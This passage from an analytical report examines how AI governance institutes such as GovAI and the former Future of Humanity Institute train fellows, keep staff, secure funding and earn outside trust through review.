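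Open calls also create a lot of work. Spending just five minutes on each of the 18,000 applications GovAI received in 2025 would take 1,500 hours, or 40 working weeks. An automated test is an understandable response, but it means that software partly determines who enters the field.

### Scholars and doctoral students at FHI

Many people were interested in working at FHI, but Sandberg recalled that candidates often seemed too narrow and not curious enough about how their work related to anyone else's. FHI therefore decided to train people itself. In 2018 it began the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at the institute. They learned largely by joining in its discussions, and had time to change subject if their first idea failed.

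FHI gave its doctoral scholarships to students at Oxford, whom the university's admissions tutors had already selected. The students took part in FHI's research while working towards a degree that any university would recognise, which GovAI's fellowships cannot offer. But a doctorate usually takes three or four years, and FHI had little more than two before the faculty's freeze stopped it from taking on new research scholars.

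Sandberg wrote that FHI's junior researchers had gone on to great things. Many probably did, but FHI had chosen them because they seemed likely to succeed.

### GovAI's fellowships, scholar posts and policy course

The seasonal fellowship began as a group of four with very little structure. It now lasts 12 weeks. Fellows on the research track spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a question with a supervisor from GovAI or its wider network, whom they meet weekly. They may produce a journal article, a white paper, an opinion piece or a blog post, depending on who needs to read it. Fellows also attend seminars, question visiting experts and comment on each other's drafts.

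In 2026 GovAI paid £12,000 for the three months, plus travel to London and weekday lunches. This equals £48,000 a year, close to the top of the range that GPI had offered an experienced economist a few years earlier. The pay would probably seem generous to a recent graduate but might not to a lawyer with a mortgage.

GovAI's research scholars stay for a year. They have more freedom and no fixed curriculum, and some take secondments. GovAI supported 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and plans to support 18 to 20 in 2026. Former scholars have gone to the EU AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute, Microsoft and the think tank Demos. Others have stayed at GovAI, including John Halstead, who moved from a scholar post to a more permanent one and now leads the team that studies how people might misuse AI.

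GovAI's part-time policy course is for people who cannot leave their jobs or studies. In early 2023 GovAI tried an eight-week version for current and future American policy staff. By 2025 it had become a twelve-week remote course of guided reading, workshops and seminars, which 16 people completed. GovAI reported that 90% of survey respondents would strongly recommend it, though with 16 participants, either the figure was rounded or some did not respond. For 2026 GovAI planned one closed round and one open to staff in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks.

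### How hard it is to get in

The seasonal fellowship has grown quickly, but the number of applicants has grown much faster.

| Year | Seasonal fellows | Applications | Fellows per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | not given | not known |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 36 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 3.7 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | 4.5 |

These application figures appear to cover only the seasonal fellowship. GovAI explicitly tied the 9,700 applications to that programme, and a year later, writing about the same programme, it described the 18,000 as nearly double that number. The acceptance rate in 2025 was therefore about 0.45%, or one in 222 applications.

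That rate is approximate because the cohort that started in January 2025 must have applied in 2024, and some people may have applied more than once. GovAI also gives two figures for its 2025 fellows, 74 in Garfinkel's introduction and 81 in the section on training. The second fits better with the 125% rise from 36 fellows in 2024 given elsewhere in the report. Using 74 would change the rate only slightly, to 0.41%.

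In 2024, applications rose more than 14-fold, while places rose by half. GovAI took this as evidence of growing interest in the field, and noticed more mid-career and senior applicants. But an online application takes little effort to send, and some of the 9,700 applicants probably knew little about AI governance, so an acceptance rate below 1% does not show that the fellows are ten times better than those of 2023. The low rate does suggest that GovAI turns away many people who could do the work, since it is unlikely that only 81 of the 18,000 were good enough.

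### What a 60% placement rate leaves out

GovAI reports that about 60% of its fellowship alumni were in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after finishing. Most of the others were in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields, including other work on AI safety. The figure was published in early 2026, before anyone in the 2025 cohorts had been out for a year, so it covers only earlier cohorts, when the programme was smaller than it is now.

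Even an accurate placement rate would not measure the programme's effect, because GovAI looks for people with strong reasoning and a serious interest in this career, who would have had a good chance of finding such a job anyway. Suppose 45% of them would have done so without the fellowship. The fellowship would then have raised the share in long-term jobs by 15 percentage points, from 45% to 60%. At £12,000 each, GovAI would have paid £80,000 in stipends for every additional person in a long-term job. If none of them would have found one otherwise, the cost would be £20,000.

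In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent thought the programme had advanced their career by a year and would increase their impact by 50%. These answers are useful, particularly because many alumni credited the people they had met, and they can remember who those people were. But alumni can't know what they would have done if they had been rejected, and people tend to be grateful to a programme that chose them.

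Rejected applicants can supply some of the missing evidence. The forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* uses "near misses" for applicants who would have been a good fit had there been room. GovAI could find out where the finalists it narrowly rejected were working a year later. If 60% of fellows and 45% of near misses had long-term jobs in the field, the difference would be a reasonable first estimate of the fellowship's effect on the people it admits.

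Apparently nobody in the field has published such a comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* looked at 17 programmes and found no comparison group, follow-up of rejected applicants or random selection in any of them. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes already have most of the data they need for a comparison, because they score their applicants and keep their contact details. GovAI has built a database of its alumni's careers and could add its rejected finalists to it.

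Researchers have measured how other kinds of fellowship affect careers. *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, from The People Lab at Harvard, uses data on more than 2,000 applicants to four American public service programmes. It compares how the careers of fellows and finalists changed from before the programme to after it. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap later shrank but remained eight years after the fellowship began. Fellows were not clearly more likely to be employed overall. More of the finalists had gone into universities, consulting or other private companies, so the programmes seem to have changed where people worked rather than whether they worked.

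This is encouraging for GovAI because it shows that a fellowship can have a large and lasting effect on people who were already motivated. But public service programmes lead fairly directly into government, and three months of research in London may have a smaller effect. GovAI would also need several years of data to measure its own fellowship's effect. With 81 fellows and 81 applicants who narrowly missed selection, chance alone could move a gap of 15 percentage points by about 15 points in either direction.

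Some narrowly rejected applicants would join another fellowship, so comparing them with GovAI's fellows would partly measure how much better GovAI's programme is than the next one. A fellow who gets the only vacancy at a think tank may also have displaced another good candidate. The effect on the field is then the difference between what the two would contribute in that job, which could be small even if the fellowship transformed the fellow's career.

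### What other fellowships report

ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, has supported more than 200 fellows. Its *Alumni outcomes* contains 12 testimonials, a profile and a list of 27 alumni with their employers. The list includes people at the AI Security Institute, RAND and Coefficient Giving, but without a placement rate, readers cannot tell how often ERA's alumni reach such places. The list is also partly out of date, since it puts Claire Dennis at GovAI although, according to the profile above it, she has since moved to Microsoft.

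IAPS publishes even less about what its fellows do afterwards. Its list of 2025 fellows describes their backgrounds, and at least four of the 27 had already worked or held a fellowship at GovAI. One of them, Oliver Ritchie, had led the British Treasury team that advised the chancellor on COVID-19, so it is hard to say how much of his later success to credit to IAPS, GovAI or the Treasury.

Horizon, an American nonprofit that pays fellows to work in government offices and think tanks in Washington, reports the highest placement rate. More than 90% of its alumni moved into full-time jobs in policy and government after their fellowships, by its account in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). The fellowships are full-time and last one or two years, according to a careers notice at Rutgers. Horizon's placements in Congress have become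 controversial. Its rate is one and a half times GovAI's, but the gap is a poor measure of relative effectiveness because Horizon counts any job in policy or government, while GovAI counts only longer-term ones in AI governance. Horizon's fellows have also already worked in policy or government for at least a year, and their hosts can offer to keep them.

*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an outside count, allows a slightly fairer comparison. It examined 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, including 118 from GovAI, 84 from ERA and 12 from IAPS. About 80% of these alumni seemed to be still working in AI safety, though the study calls this finding preliminary and relied on AI tools and quick judgements. The sample included only alumni who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. If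 the sample was half of all alumni, the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other half are doing.

The same count found that 21.5% of the alumni had done at least one other fellowship. ERA seems to act as a first step, since 20.2% of its alumni went on to another, compared with 10.2% of GovAI's. The author thought repeat fellowships were inefficient. One commenter compared them to students doing several internships, which seems fair if each programme teaches something new. The pattern is less reassuring if people take a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job after the first. Repeat fellowships also make placement rates harder to interpret, because ERA, GovAI and IAPS can all count the same person.

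### Who the programmes miss

Experienced professionals have the most to give up by taking a fellowship. A head of department can't easily leave for three months in London with no job promised at the end. GovAI says it can sometimes adjust its fellowship for exceptional senior candidates. It also planned a Senior Visiting Fellowship for 2025, but its account of that year's training doesn't mention one. IAPS has gone further and named some of its participants senior fellows. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists Yvette Bourcicot, who led teams making personnel policy for 1.4 million American soldiers and civilians and helped write the Pentagon's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons. Someone with her experience needs an introduction to the field much more than lessons in how government works.

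Until recently, most of the training was also for researchers, although institutes need people to run events, manage projects and talk to the press. In 2026 GovAI added an Applied Track to its summer fellowship for people with experience in such work. Some of that summer's projects came from the AI Security Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and AIGI at Oxford, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. A fellow might organise a series of events, plan an organisation's publicity or automate some of its office work. Applicants take an abstract reasoning test and a paid work test, and GovAI checks their references. IAPS now has an applied track too, which its *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* recommends to people from government, event organising and grantmaking.

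In Sandberg's experience at FHI, the most successful operations staff joined in the research discussions. A three-month placement lets both sides find out whether someone wants to do that, which is a reason to offer a fellowship to a good accountant or event manager instead of hiring one directly and explaining AI governance on the job. Placements also give small organisations help that they might not be able to recruit for themselves. The operations track is too new for GovAI to know how many of its fellows will stay.

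Distance is a harder problem. GovAI accepts applications from anywhere and can sponsor three-month visas, but its fellows must come to London or Washington. The Washington programme is for careers in American policy, so it is little help to someone who wants to advise the government of Kenya or Brazil. Remote courses cost less and suit people with families. Horizon's Career Accelerator, for example, runs online for nine months and matches each participant with a mentor, according to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). But online courses are weakest at helping participants meet people, which GovAI's alumni said had helped their careers a great deal.

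Another solution is to run fellowships outside the usual cities. AI Safety South Africa brought ten fellows to Cape Town for three months to study cooperative AI, or how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. Mentors came from Google DeepMind, MIT and the University of Toronto. About one applicant in 100 got a place, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. That implies about 1,000 applicants, so there is evidently interest in such programmes. It is less certain that the fellows can find jobs near home, because most of the institutes that would employ them are in Britain and the United States.

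### Training people when time may be short

The large field needed under Clarke's growth model takes years to build. Transformative AI, AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive before then. Experts can predict that AI advances will come later than they do, as GovAI's forecasting study on biological capabilities showed.

Lennart Heim is GovAI's best example of how fast training can work. He joined the winter fellowship with limited experience, became a research scholar and then got a staff post. Within two years, according to GovAI, he was a leading figure in the field, and policymakers regularly asked for his advice on compute governance, the use of computer chips and data centres to influence how AI develops. He then left to lead a team at RAND. GovAI calls him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training, so his career is a best case and may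 not be typical. He also chose a new subject that was about to matter to governments, so he did not have to overtake experts who had spent twenty years on it.

Even at Heim's speed, training a leading expert takes years. Applications for GovAI's winter fellowship closed in July 2026, and the fellows start in January 2027. A fellow who matched Heim's speed would be a leading expert in early 2029, and a more typical fellow would take longer. A student who started a doctorate in autumn 2027 would probably finish in 2030 or 2031.

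If transformative AI arrived in 2028, the doctoral student would still be writing a thesis. The winter fellow could have been working at the AI Security Institute for a year, in a junior but useful post. An experienced official who needed only three months to learn about AI might already be advising a minister. The sooner transformative AI is expected, the stronger the case for recruiting people with existing expertise and placing them where decisions are made. Teaching research skills from scratch becomes harder to justify, particularly if AI systems will soon do much of the research.

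Training also takes experts' time. If each of the 81 fellows in 2025 met a supervisor for an hour a week, the meetings took 972 hours, or about half a year of one person's work, not counting time spent reading drafts. That time is easy to justify if a few of the fellows become as useful as their supervisors, but harder to justify if the supervisors have only two years left in which their own advice can make a difference.

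But transformative AI would not end the need for governance. Governments would still have to decide who may use the systems, how to share the gains and what to do when something goes wrong, and they would probably want more advice than before. Transformative AI could also arrive later than forecast. An institute that stopped training beginners in 2026 because it expected everything to be settled by 2028 would then have few people ready for senior posts in 2036.

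## Keeping staff, knowledge and money over the years

An institute that trains people for senior posts ten years from now has to last that long itself, or leave behind something that does. The organisation, its people, their knowledge and the direction of their research can all last, but some may last without the others.

FHI closed in 2024, but many of its people and topics carried on elsewhere. Georg Arndt, once its project manager, is GovAI's chief of staff. Jade Leung, who was in FHI's AI governance team when it started in 2017, had become the prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute by late 2025, according to GovAI. Long before FHI closed, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's research on which jobs computers could take over had moved to a new Oxford Martin programme on technology and employment, and FHI's study of how insurers' shared risk models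 might all fail at once had moved to Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. But Sandberg conceded that many of FHI's successors are unlike it or have different goals, so they may not have continued its habit of searching widely for neglected questions.

GovAI has lasted, but its research has changed. Its list of 2021 publications began with political science and international relations, and included a study of the failed attempt in the 1940s to put nuclear weapons under international control. By 2025 its researchers were mostly working on company safety practices, threats from AI misuse, regulation, AI agents and the economy. A donor who had supported GovAI for its diplomatic history would have found hardly any of that work there by then.

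### Fixed terms and permanent posts

FHI hired people for two or three years, mainly because Oxford made it so hard to dismiss anyone, and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. Sandberg thought short contracts also helped by putting off careerists and selecting people who loved the work. They probably also put off people with children or a mortgage, who may love the work just as much.

GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff, counting both permanent staff and visitors on one-year posts, up from about 30 a year earlier. During the year it offered longer-term posts to three former research scholars, equal to roughly a fifth of one year's group.

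The comparison below is hypothetical. Suppose 40 people start on the same day, and each year a fifth of those who could stay choose to leave. On FHI's terms, all 40 have two-year contracts and 12 accept extensions. On GovAI's terms, 25 have permanent posts and 15 have one-year posts. All 15 on one-year posts finish their year, and three stay on.

| People remaining from the original 40 | After one year | After two years | After three years |
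|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's terms | 32 | 12 | 10 |
| GovAI's terms | 23 | 18 | 15 |

An institute on GovAI's terms loses more people in the first year, but most of them are visitors who were expected to leave. On FHI's terms, more than half of the remaining staff leave at once when the contracts end. Three-year contracts would only delay the drop, from 20 people on the last day to 12 the day after. Real start dates vary, so an institute would rarely lose so many people in one week, but it would lose about the same number in total.

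The result depends heavily on how many people choose to leave. If only a tenth leave each year, about 21 remain after three years on GovAI's terms and 11 on FHI's. Permanent contracts are therefore most useful to an institute that people don't want to leave. Either institute would normally replace the people it lost, so the table matters most when an institute can't hire, as at FHI once the hiring freeze began.

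An annual turnover of a fifth is a reasonable guess. In its report on 2023 and early 2024, GovAI named three core staff who had left, at a time when the whole team, including visitors, was about 25 people. Its next two annual reports do not list departures, so outsiders can see who has joined since then but cannot calculate turnover.

### Who gains when people leave

Two of those three went to Anthropic. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI outside Oxford, left in early 2023 to be chief of staff to the company's president. Emma Bluemke, who had managed GovAI's research, left to build new programmes there. The third, Lennart Heim, went to RAND. Research scholars have also moved to Google DeepMind, government bodies and think tanks such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

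Whether the field loses by such a move depends on what the person does next and whether others can use it. The field seems to have gained from both Heim's move and Leung's. Heim stayed on as an adjunct fellow, and GovAI listed his paper on trends in AI supercomputers among its 2025 outputs. Policymakers can read the paper whoever pays him. Leung can act on the kind of advice that an institute can only offer.

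Le Roux's move is harder to judge. A chief of staff to a company's president probably has little time for governance research, and much of what le Roux learns about Anthropic's decisions is likely to be confidential. Anthropic may behave better with someone in that office who understands the subject, but nobody outside can check this. The loss to GovAI is clearer, because le Roux knew the reasons for its early structures.

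It also matters whether the person leaves behind someone who can do the job. Bluemke built the seasonal fellowship into an organised programme. Valerie Belu took it over in early 2024, and by 2025 it had more than three times as many fellows as in Bluemke's last full year. If a programme grows like that after its builder leaves, the institute has probably kept most of what the builder knew. An institute that loses its only expert on chip exports is worse off, because a new graduate will need years to replace them.

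### Succession and memory

When Dafoe stepped back as GovAI's director in 2021, his successor, Ben Garfinkel, had been in the organisation for five years and already knew its staff, funders and unfinished work. Dafoe stayed on as an adviser until 2024, so Garfinkel could still consult him. FHI never had to manage such a change because Bostrom led it throughout.

Handovers lower down are more frequent. Luca Righetti joined GovAI in early 2025, started its team on threats from AI misuse, and within about a year had passed it to John Halstead and moved to more practical biosecurity work. At least four people have run GovAI's operations since 2021. They include both le Roux and the chief of staff, as well as Ryan Fugate and Abraham Rowe, who has held the role since June 2025. Rowe had experience running a research nonprofit as chief operating officer at Rethink Priorities, but he had to learn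 how GovAI worked from colleagues and files.

A research manager can make such changes less disruptive. GovAI described the job as helping researchers coordinate, handling the practical side of projects, and getting the results to people who can use them. Someone who does this across many projects can remember, for example, why a survey of officials failed three years earlier, even after the researcher who ran it has left. In 2024 Stephen Clare became a research manager at GovAI, with particular responsibility for the research scholars, who have the least time to learn these things for themselves. GovAI promoted Aquila Hassan to research manager in 2025 and planned to add another in 2026.

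Written records preserve less of what an institute knows. FHI's staff worked out many of their ideas on large whiteboards, which Sandberg called the institute's "shared brains", and missed them after moving offices in 2021. The next year FHI lost control of its website, so Sandberg's history often had to cite copies of its pages from the Internet Archive, a separate nonprofit. He also used these copies to trace how the institute's stated mission had changed since 2005. GovAI publishes a list of its outputs every year, which makes its finished work much easier to follow. A list of publications omits projects that researchers abandoned, though, and these may be more useful to a successor.

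Former colleagues can fill some of the gaps if they stay in touch with the institute. GovAI held its first alumni reunion in 2025 and then advertised for a head of community and partnerships, whose duties include keeping in touch with former fellows. Leung spoke at its London event that November, four years after GovAI left Oxford. Alumni networks cost little to run, but they depend on the organisation surviving. FHI's former staff have had to rely on friendships and on the other institutes that hired them.

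### FHI's income

FHI began with several modest funders and later came to rely on one large one. According to Sandberg, 60% of its funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. The School gave £2.5 million in two rounds, and Amlin gave £900,000 for the work on insurers' models. With the private gifts, the total was a little over £4 million, or less than £400,000 a year.

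Those percentages leave out some grants that Sandberg mentions elsewhere. The European Research Council awarded FHI €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution, and FHI researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Counting both grants in full would reduce the Martin School's share to a little over a third. FHI probably spent much of this money after 2016, which may be why Sandberg left it out.

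Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and offered up to £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times as large as all the funding in Sandberg's 60-20-20 split. Unlike an insurer or a research council, the foundation shared FHI's aims, and it let the staff choose their own questions. But the earlier funders had different reasons for giving, so they were unlikely to all stop at once. By 2018 FHI's growth depended on one foundation's opinion of it and on the faculty's willingness to process the money.

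### GovAI's spending and funders

GovAI's spending has tripled in two years.

| Year | Total expenses | Spent on staff | Large funders that GovAI named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.9 million | $2.5 million, including contractors | Open Philanthropy, Waking Up Foundation, Fickel Family Foundation, one anonymous donor |
| 2024 | $6.07 million | about $3.6 million | Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV, several anonymous donors |
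| 2025 | $11.9 million | about $7.1 million | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy |

About 60% of spending in 2025 went on staff, including fellows. Another 20% went on offices and equipment, including rent, which is one of the hardest costs to cut in a bad year, and the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. The last 20% went on lawyers and other contractors, events and travel. Spending on offices and equipment roughly quadrupled, from about $0.6 million in 2024, when it was only 10% of a much smaller budget, to $2.4 million in 2025.

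GovAI does not say how much each funder gave, but Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, worth $13.0 million in all. Five of them, dated 2024 or early 2025, total $6.9 million, or 39% of what GovAI spent in those two years. This percentage is rough, because some of the money may be for later years and GovAI may have received more after February 2025. It is still lower than one might expect, because in spring 2024 GovAI was about to secure a commitment from Open Philanthropy that it thought would cover most of its expenses for two years, with room to grow. Perhaps GovAI grew faster than planned, or other donors gave more.

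GovAI seems to depend less on one funder than it used to. The EA Forum's wiki entry lists what three funders had given it by July 2022: Open Philanthropy almost $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds more than $170,000. Open Philanthropy gave about 80% of the three funders' total.

It is unclear how much of the change GovAI brought about deliberately. In its spring 2024 report, it promised to find a wider range of donors and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. A year later it still expected to hire one, and its report on 2025 lists 11 new operations staff but no fundraiser. Small donors gave just over $100,000 in 2023, enough to fund GovAI for about ten days.

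### How long the money lasts

A simple formula gives an institute's runway in months:

runway = reserves ÷ (monthly spending − assured monthly income)

An institute has an unlimited runway if its assured income covers all its spending. Suppose an institute spends $1 million a month, about what GovAI spent in 2025, and has $6 million in reserve. This is again an illustration, since GovAI's annual reports do not give its reserves. The institute breaks even, with $600,000 a month from its largest donor and $400,000 from the others, until the largest donor withdraws.

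| What happens next | Calculation | Runway in months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 6 ÷ (1.0 − 0.4) | 10 |
| The other donors also halve their gifts | 6 ÷ (1.0 − 0.2) | 7.5 |
| The institute may not use $2 million of its reserves for general costs | 4 ÷ (1.0 − 0.4) | 6.7 |
| It cuts spending by 30% at once | 6 ÷ (0.7 − 0.4) | 20 |
| It makes the same cut after four months | 4 + 3.6 ÷ (0.7 − 0.4) | 16 |

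Waiting four months shortens the institute's life by another four months, though a director who hopes to win the donor back will be tempted to wait. Cutting 30% immediately is also hard, because staff have notice periods and the institute is bound by its lease. The people who can leave most easily may go first, and they are often the ones the institute most needs to keep.

Growth also shortens the time an institute's reserves will last. A reserve that would have paid for all of GovAI's work for a year at its 2024 level would have lasted about six months in 2025.

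### Why long, unrestricted grants may matter more than large ones

As the third row of the table shows, if a donor gives an institute $2 million for a series of conferences, the institute cannot use it to pay its researchers when another donor leaves. Restrictions can also distort the research. Sandberg quotes an old online commenter who explained that FHI, in its early years, lacked unrestricted money and so had to chase academic grants, some of them for less important work. The commenter worried that private donors would then see this work as a reason not to give.

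The length of a grant determines what kind of job an institute can offer. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, including a share of the rent and administration. A grant of $3 million spread over five years pays for three people who can each plan a five-year project. A grant of $4 million that must be spent within a year pays for 20 people, if the institute can hire them in time, but they will all have to start looking for other jobs before the year ends. Much of the larger grant might also never be spent on research, as FHI's unspent grant suggests.

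By this standard, Open Philanthropy has treated GovAI fairly well. About three quarters of the $13 million was for general support, which GovAI can spend on any part of its work. In a typical case, Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 over two years. Even the grant described in Good Ventures' *GovAI — AI Governance Field-building (February 2025)* (2025) covered research as well as training. But $400,000 spread over two years would cover less than 2% of GovAI's monthly spending in 2025, so a long grant doesn't provide much security unless it is also reasonably large.

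Funders have good reasons to keep some grants short. A ten-year grant can keep an institute open after it has stopped being useful, a risk that also worried Sandberg. A funder who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 has little reason to promise money for 2035. Funders can address both concerns by guaranteeing a few years of general support and deciding on renewal well before the money runs out. If they decide not to renew, the institute has time to find another donor or close in an orderly way.

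### The collapse of FTX

Work on global catastrophes lost a large donor in November 2022, when FTX collapsed. The company's philanthropic arm had briefly been a major funder of this work, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2022).

AI Impacts, a small group that studies how AI may develop, expected an FTX grant to pay for its 2022 survey of AI researchers, but the money never came. That December, Stewart and Grace (2022) appealed to other donors and asked whether anyone would like the credit for covering the roughly $30,000 the group had spent paying participants. AI Impacts had about $662,000 left, enough for five to eight months depending on how frugal it was. One of its recent grants, $364,893 from Open Philanthropy, was for only three months of support. A group with so few months of funding has to start raising money again almost as soon as it has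 finished.

When a company goes bankrupt, those recovering money for its creditors can sometimes demand that charities return recent gifts, as happened to some recipients of FTX grants. A careful treasurer would leave money that a court may take back out of the reserve calculation.

GovAI seems to have escaped the direct damage. FTX is not among the funders GovAI named for 2021 or 2023, or those on the EA Forum's list from July 2022. GovAI depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which kept funding it. AI Impacts had a wider mix of supporters for its size, including Open Philanthropy and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but still came within months of running out of money. The number of donors mattered less than whether they really had the money and how soon the next grant would arrive.

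### Funding at the end of 2026

Coefficient Giving is still the field's largest philanthropic funder, and most of its money has come from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. By late 2025 the couple had given more than $4 billion to all causes, over $600 million of it in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. They had about $21 billion left, counting Moskovitz's own fortune and their foundation, and wanted to give most of it away as quickly as they could. Coefficient Giving is therefore unlikely to run out of money soon, and a change in its priorities is a greater risk to an institute that relies on it.

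Since November 2025, Coefficient Giving has invited other donors to join its funds if they give more than $250,000 a year. This makes it less dependent on one couple, but does much less to reduce its grantees' dependence on Coefficient Giving. If ten donors support GovAI through one fund, the same Coefficient Giving staff still decide whether to renew the grant.

More money may come from people who work at AI companies. In early 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their wealth was worth about $37.8 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. By the time the company listed on the stock market that autumn, the pledge's value had tripled to $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many of Anthropic's 5,300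 employees also expect to become rich, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI listed. That projection covers all causes, and only part of the money will go to AI governance. Charities working on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for it, and founders who have pledged to give have not said when they will.

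The new donors will also be less independent of one another than their number suggests. Stan argues that money for scrutinising AI companies now depends on what investors think those companies are worth. If Anthropic's shares fell by two thirds, its co-founders' pledge would return to roughly its early 2026 value, and thousands of employees would have less to give in the same week. When an institute estimates how long its funding will last, 50 donors at Anthropic are therefore close to a single donor. Moskovitz's fortune might lose less value because it came mainly from Facebook, though Facebook's parent company, Meta, has also invested heavily in AI.

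The comparison with FTX holds only in part. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. Recipients would keep money already in the bank but could lose pledges for later years. Kaufman had also argued that if a lot of money is coming next year, a donation now is worth more than usual because it reaches charities before that money arrives.

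The timing of donations matters to institutes with little money in reserve. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, and they will then have to choose among many applicants. In December 2022, AI Impacts had enough money for five to eight months. An institute in the same position in November 2026 would run out between April and July 2027.

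## Scrutiny, independence and outside trust

Much of the money that institutes hope for in 2027 will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Readers of an institute's report on those companies can reasonably ask who checked it and who paid for it. While GovAI was part of Oxford, readers could rely partly on the university's reputation. Since leaving, it has had to win their trust in other ways.

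### What a university adds to a finding

In peer review, the editors of a journal or conference ask a few specialists to read a submitted paper, usually anonymously. The specialists look for errors and advise the editors to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Researchers at independent institutes can submit papers too, but academics have a strong reason to do so because universities hire and promote people largely on their publications. A GovAI researcher may see no need for peer review if their memo has already reached the relevant minister.

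Universities also put researchers near people who disagree with them. An economist who predicts that AI will double economic growth may have colleagues who forecast less growth and would be glad to find a mistake in the prediction. Researchers at an institute that selects people for their interest in one cause will have fewer such colleagues. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study, describes a divide between AI safety and AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes. Some of the experts interviewed thought the two fields had much the same goals and that the hard part was finding the right people on the other side. They welcomed conferences meant for both fields, but felt that safety still dominated these events because "the safety groups have money and presence".

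Rivals can also come from outside universities. AlgorithmWatch, which works mainly on AI's present effects, accepts in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that long-term risks matter, but objects that superintelligence gets outsized attention when existing models already need governing. It also finds weaknesses in how longtermists and effective altruists think about AI's social and political effects. An institute can ignore a critic like this more easily than a university department can ignore its own professors.

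A permanent professor can embarrass a donor or a minister and keep the job. Few people at FHI had this protection, so those who moved to GovAI gave up little protection by leaving. They probably lost more in public trust. A Pew survey found that most American adults are confident that scientists will act in the public's interest, but a new institute cannot assume that this confidence extends to its staff.

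### Faster substitutes

Independent institutes review much of their work before publishing it. Eleven people, for example, reviewed Luca Righetti's epidemic estimate for GovAI, which is more reviewers than most journal articles get. The main difference from journal review is that an institute can choose its own reviewers and publish despite their objections, whereas a journal's editors choose the reviewers and can refuse the paper.

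Many researchers also post preprints (papers put online before peer review) or publish on forums such as LessWrong. Forum readers can give quick, useful criticism, and one of them spotted the flaw in McAleese's growth curves. But people who read the same forum often share assumptions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers must win the trust of existing members to join the more selective AI Alignment Forum, and working on alignment professionally is not enough.

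Members of an advisory board can ask why an institute has spent a year on one subject, but they seldom check the calculations in a report.

The usual argument for these substitutes is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. In governance, the government often sets the deadline, and a comment on a draft rule is almost worthless once the consultation has closed. Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. So many overworked reviewers have handed the task to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, expanded its ethics statement to condemn the practice.

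Speed only partly explains why some researchers skip peer review, since they can post a preprint today and send the same paper to a journal tomorrow. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has described the reasons that safety researchers outside universities give for avoiding traditional venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, some that they did not know how to write a machine learning paper, and others that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Only the last reason has much to do with time. The need for speed justifies publishing before review, but not skipping review, especially when a legislature may write a paper's numbers into a law that lasts ten years.

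Some evidence suggests that outsiders rarely check technical work. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten alignment papers, and none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. If a quarter of all such papers cited a check of this kind, a random sample of ten would include no such paper only about 6% of the time, so the practice is probably uncommon. However, this was a pilot, Navaie scored the papers alone, and a paper that reports a new result can't cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Nine of the ten papers did discuss the remaining risks or limits of their results in some substance.

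Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply to safety research. The code includes graded levels of disclosure, so that someone can check researchers' claims without dangerous or commercially confidential details being published. Governance institutes could use a similar scheme for work on biological weapons, where the evidence behind an estimate may be too dangerous to publish. Nobody appears to have counted how often outsiders verify governance papers.

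### How the community produces knowledge

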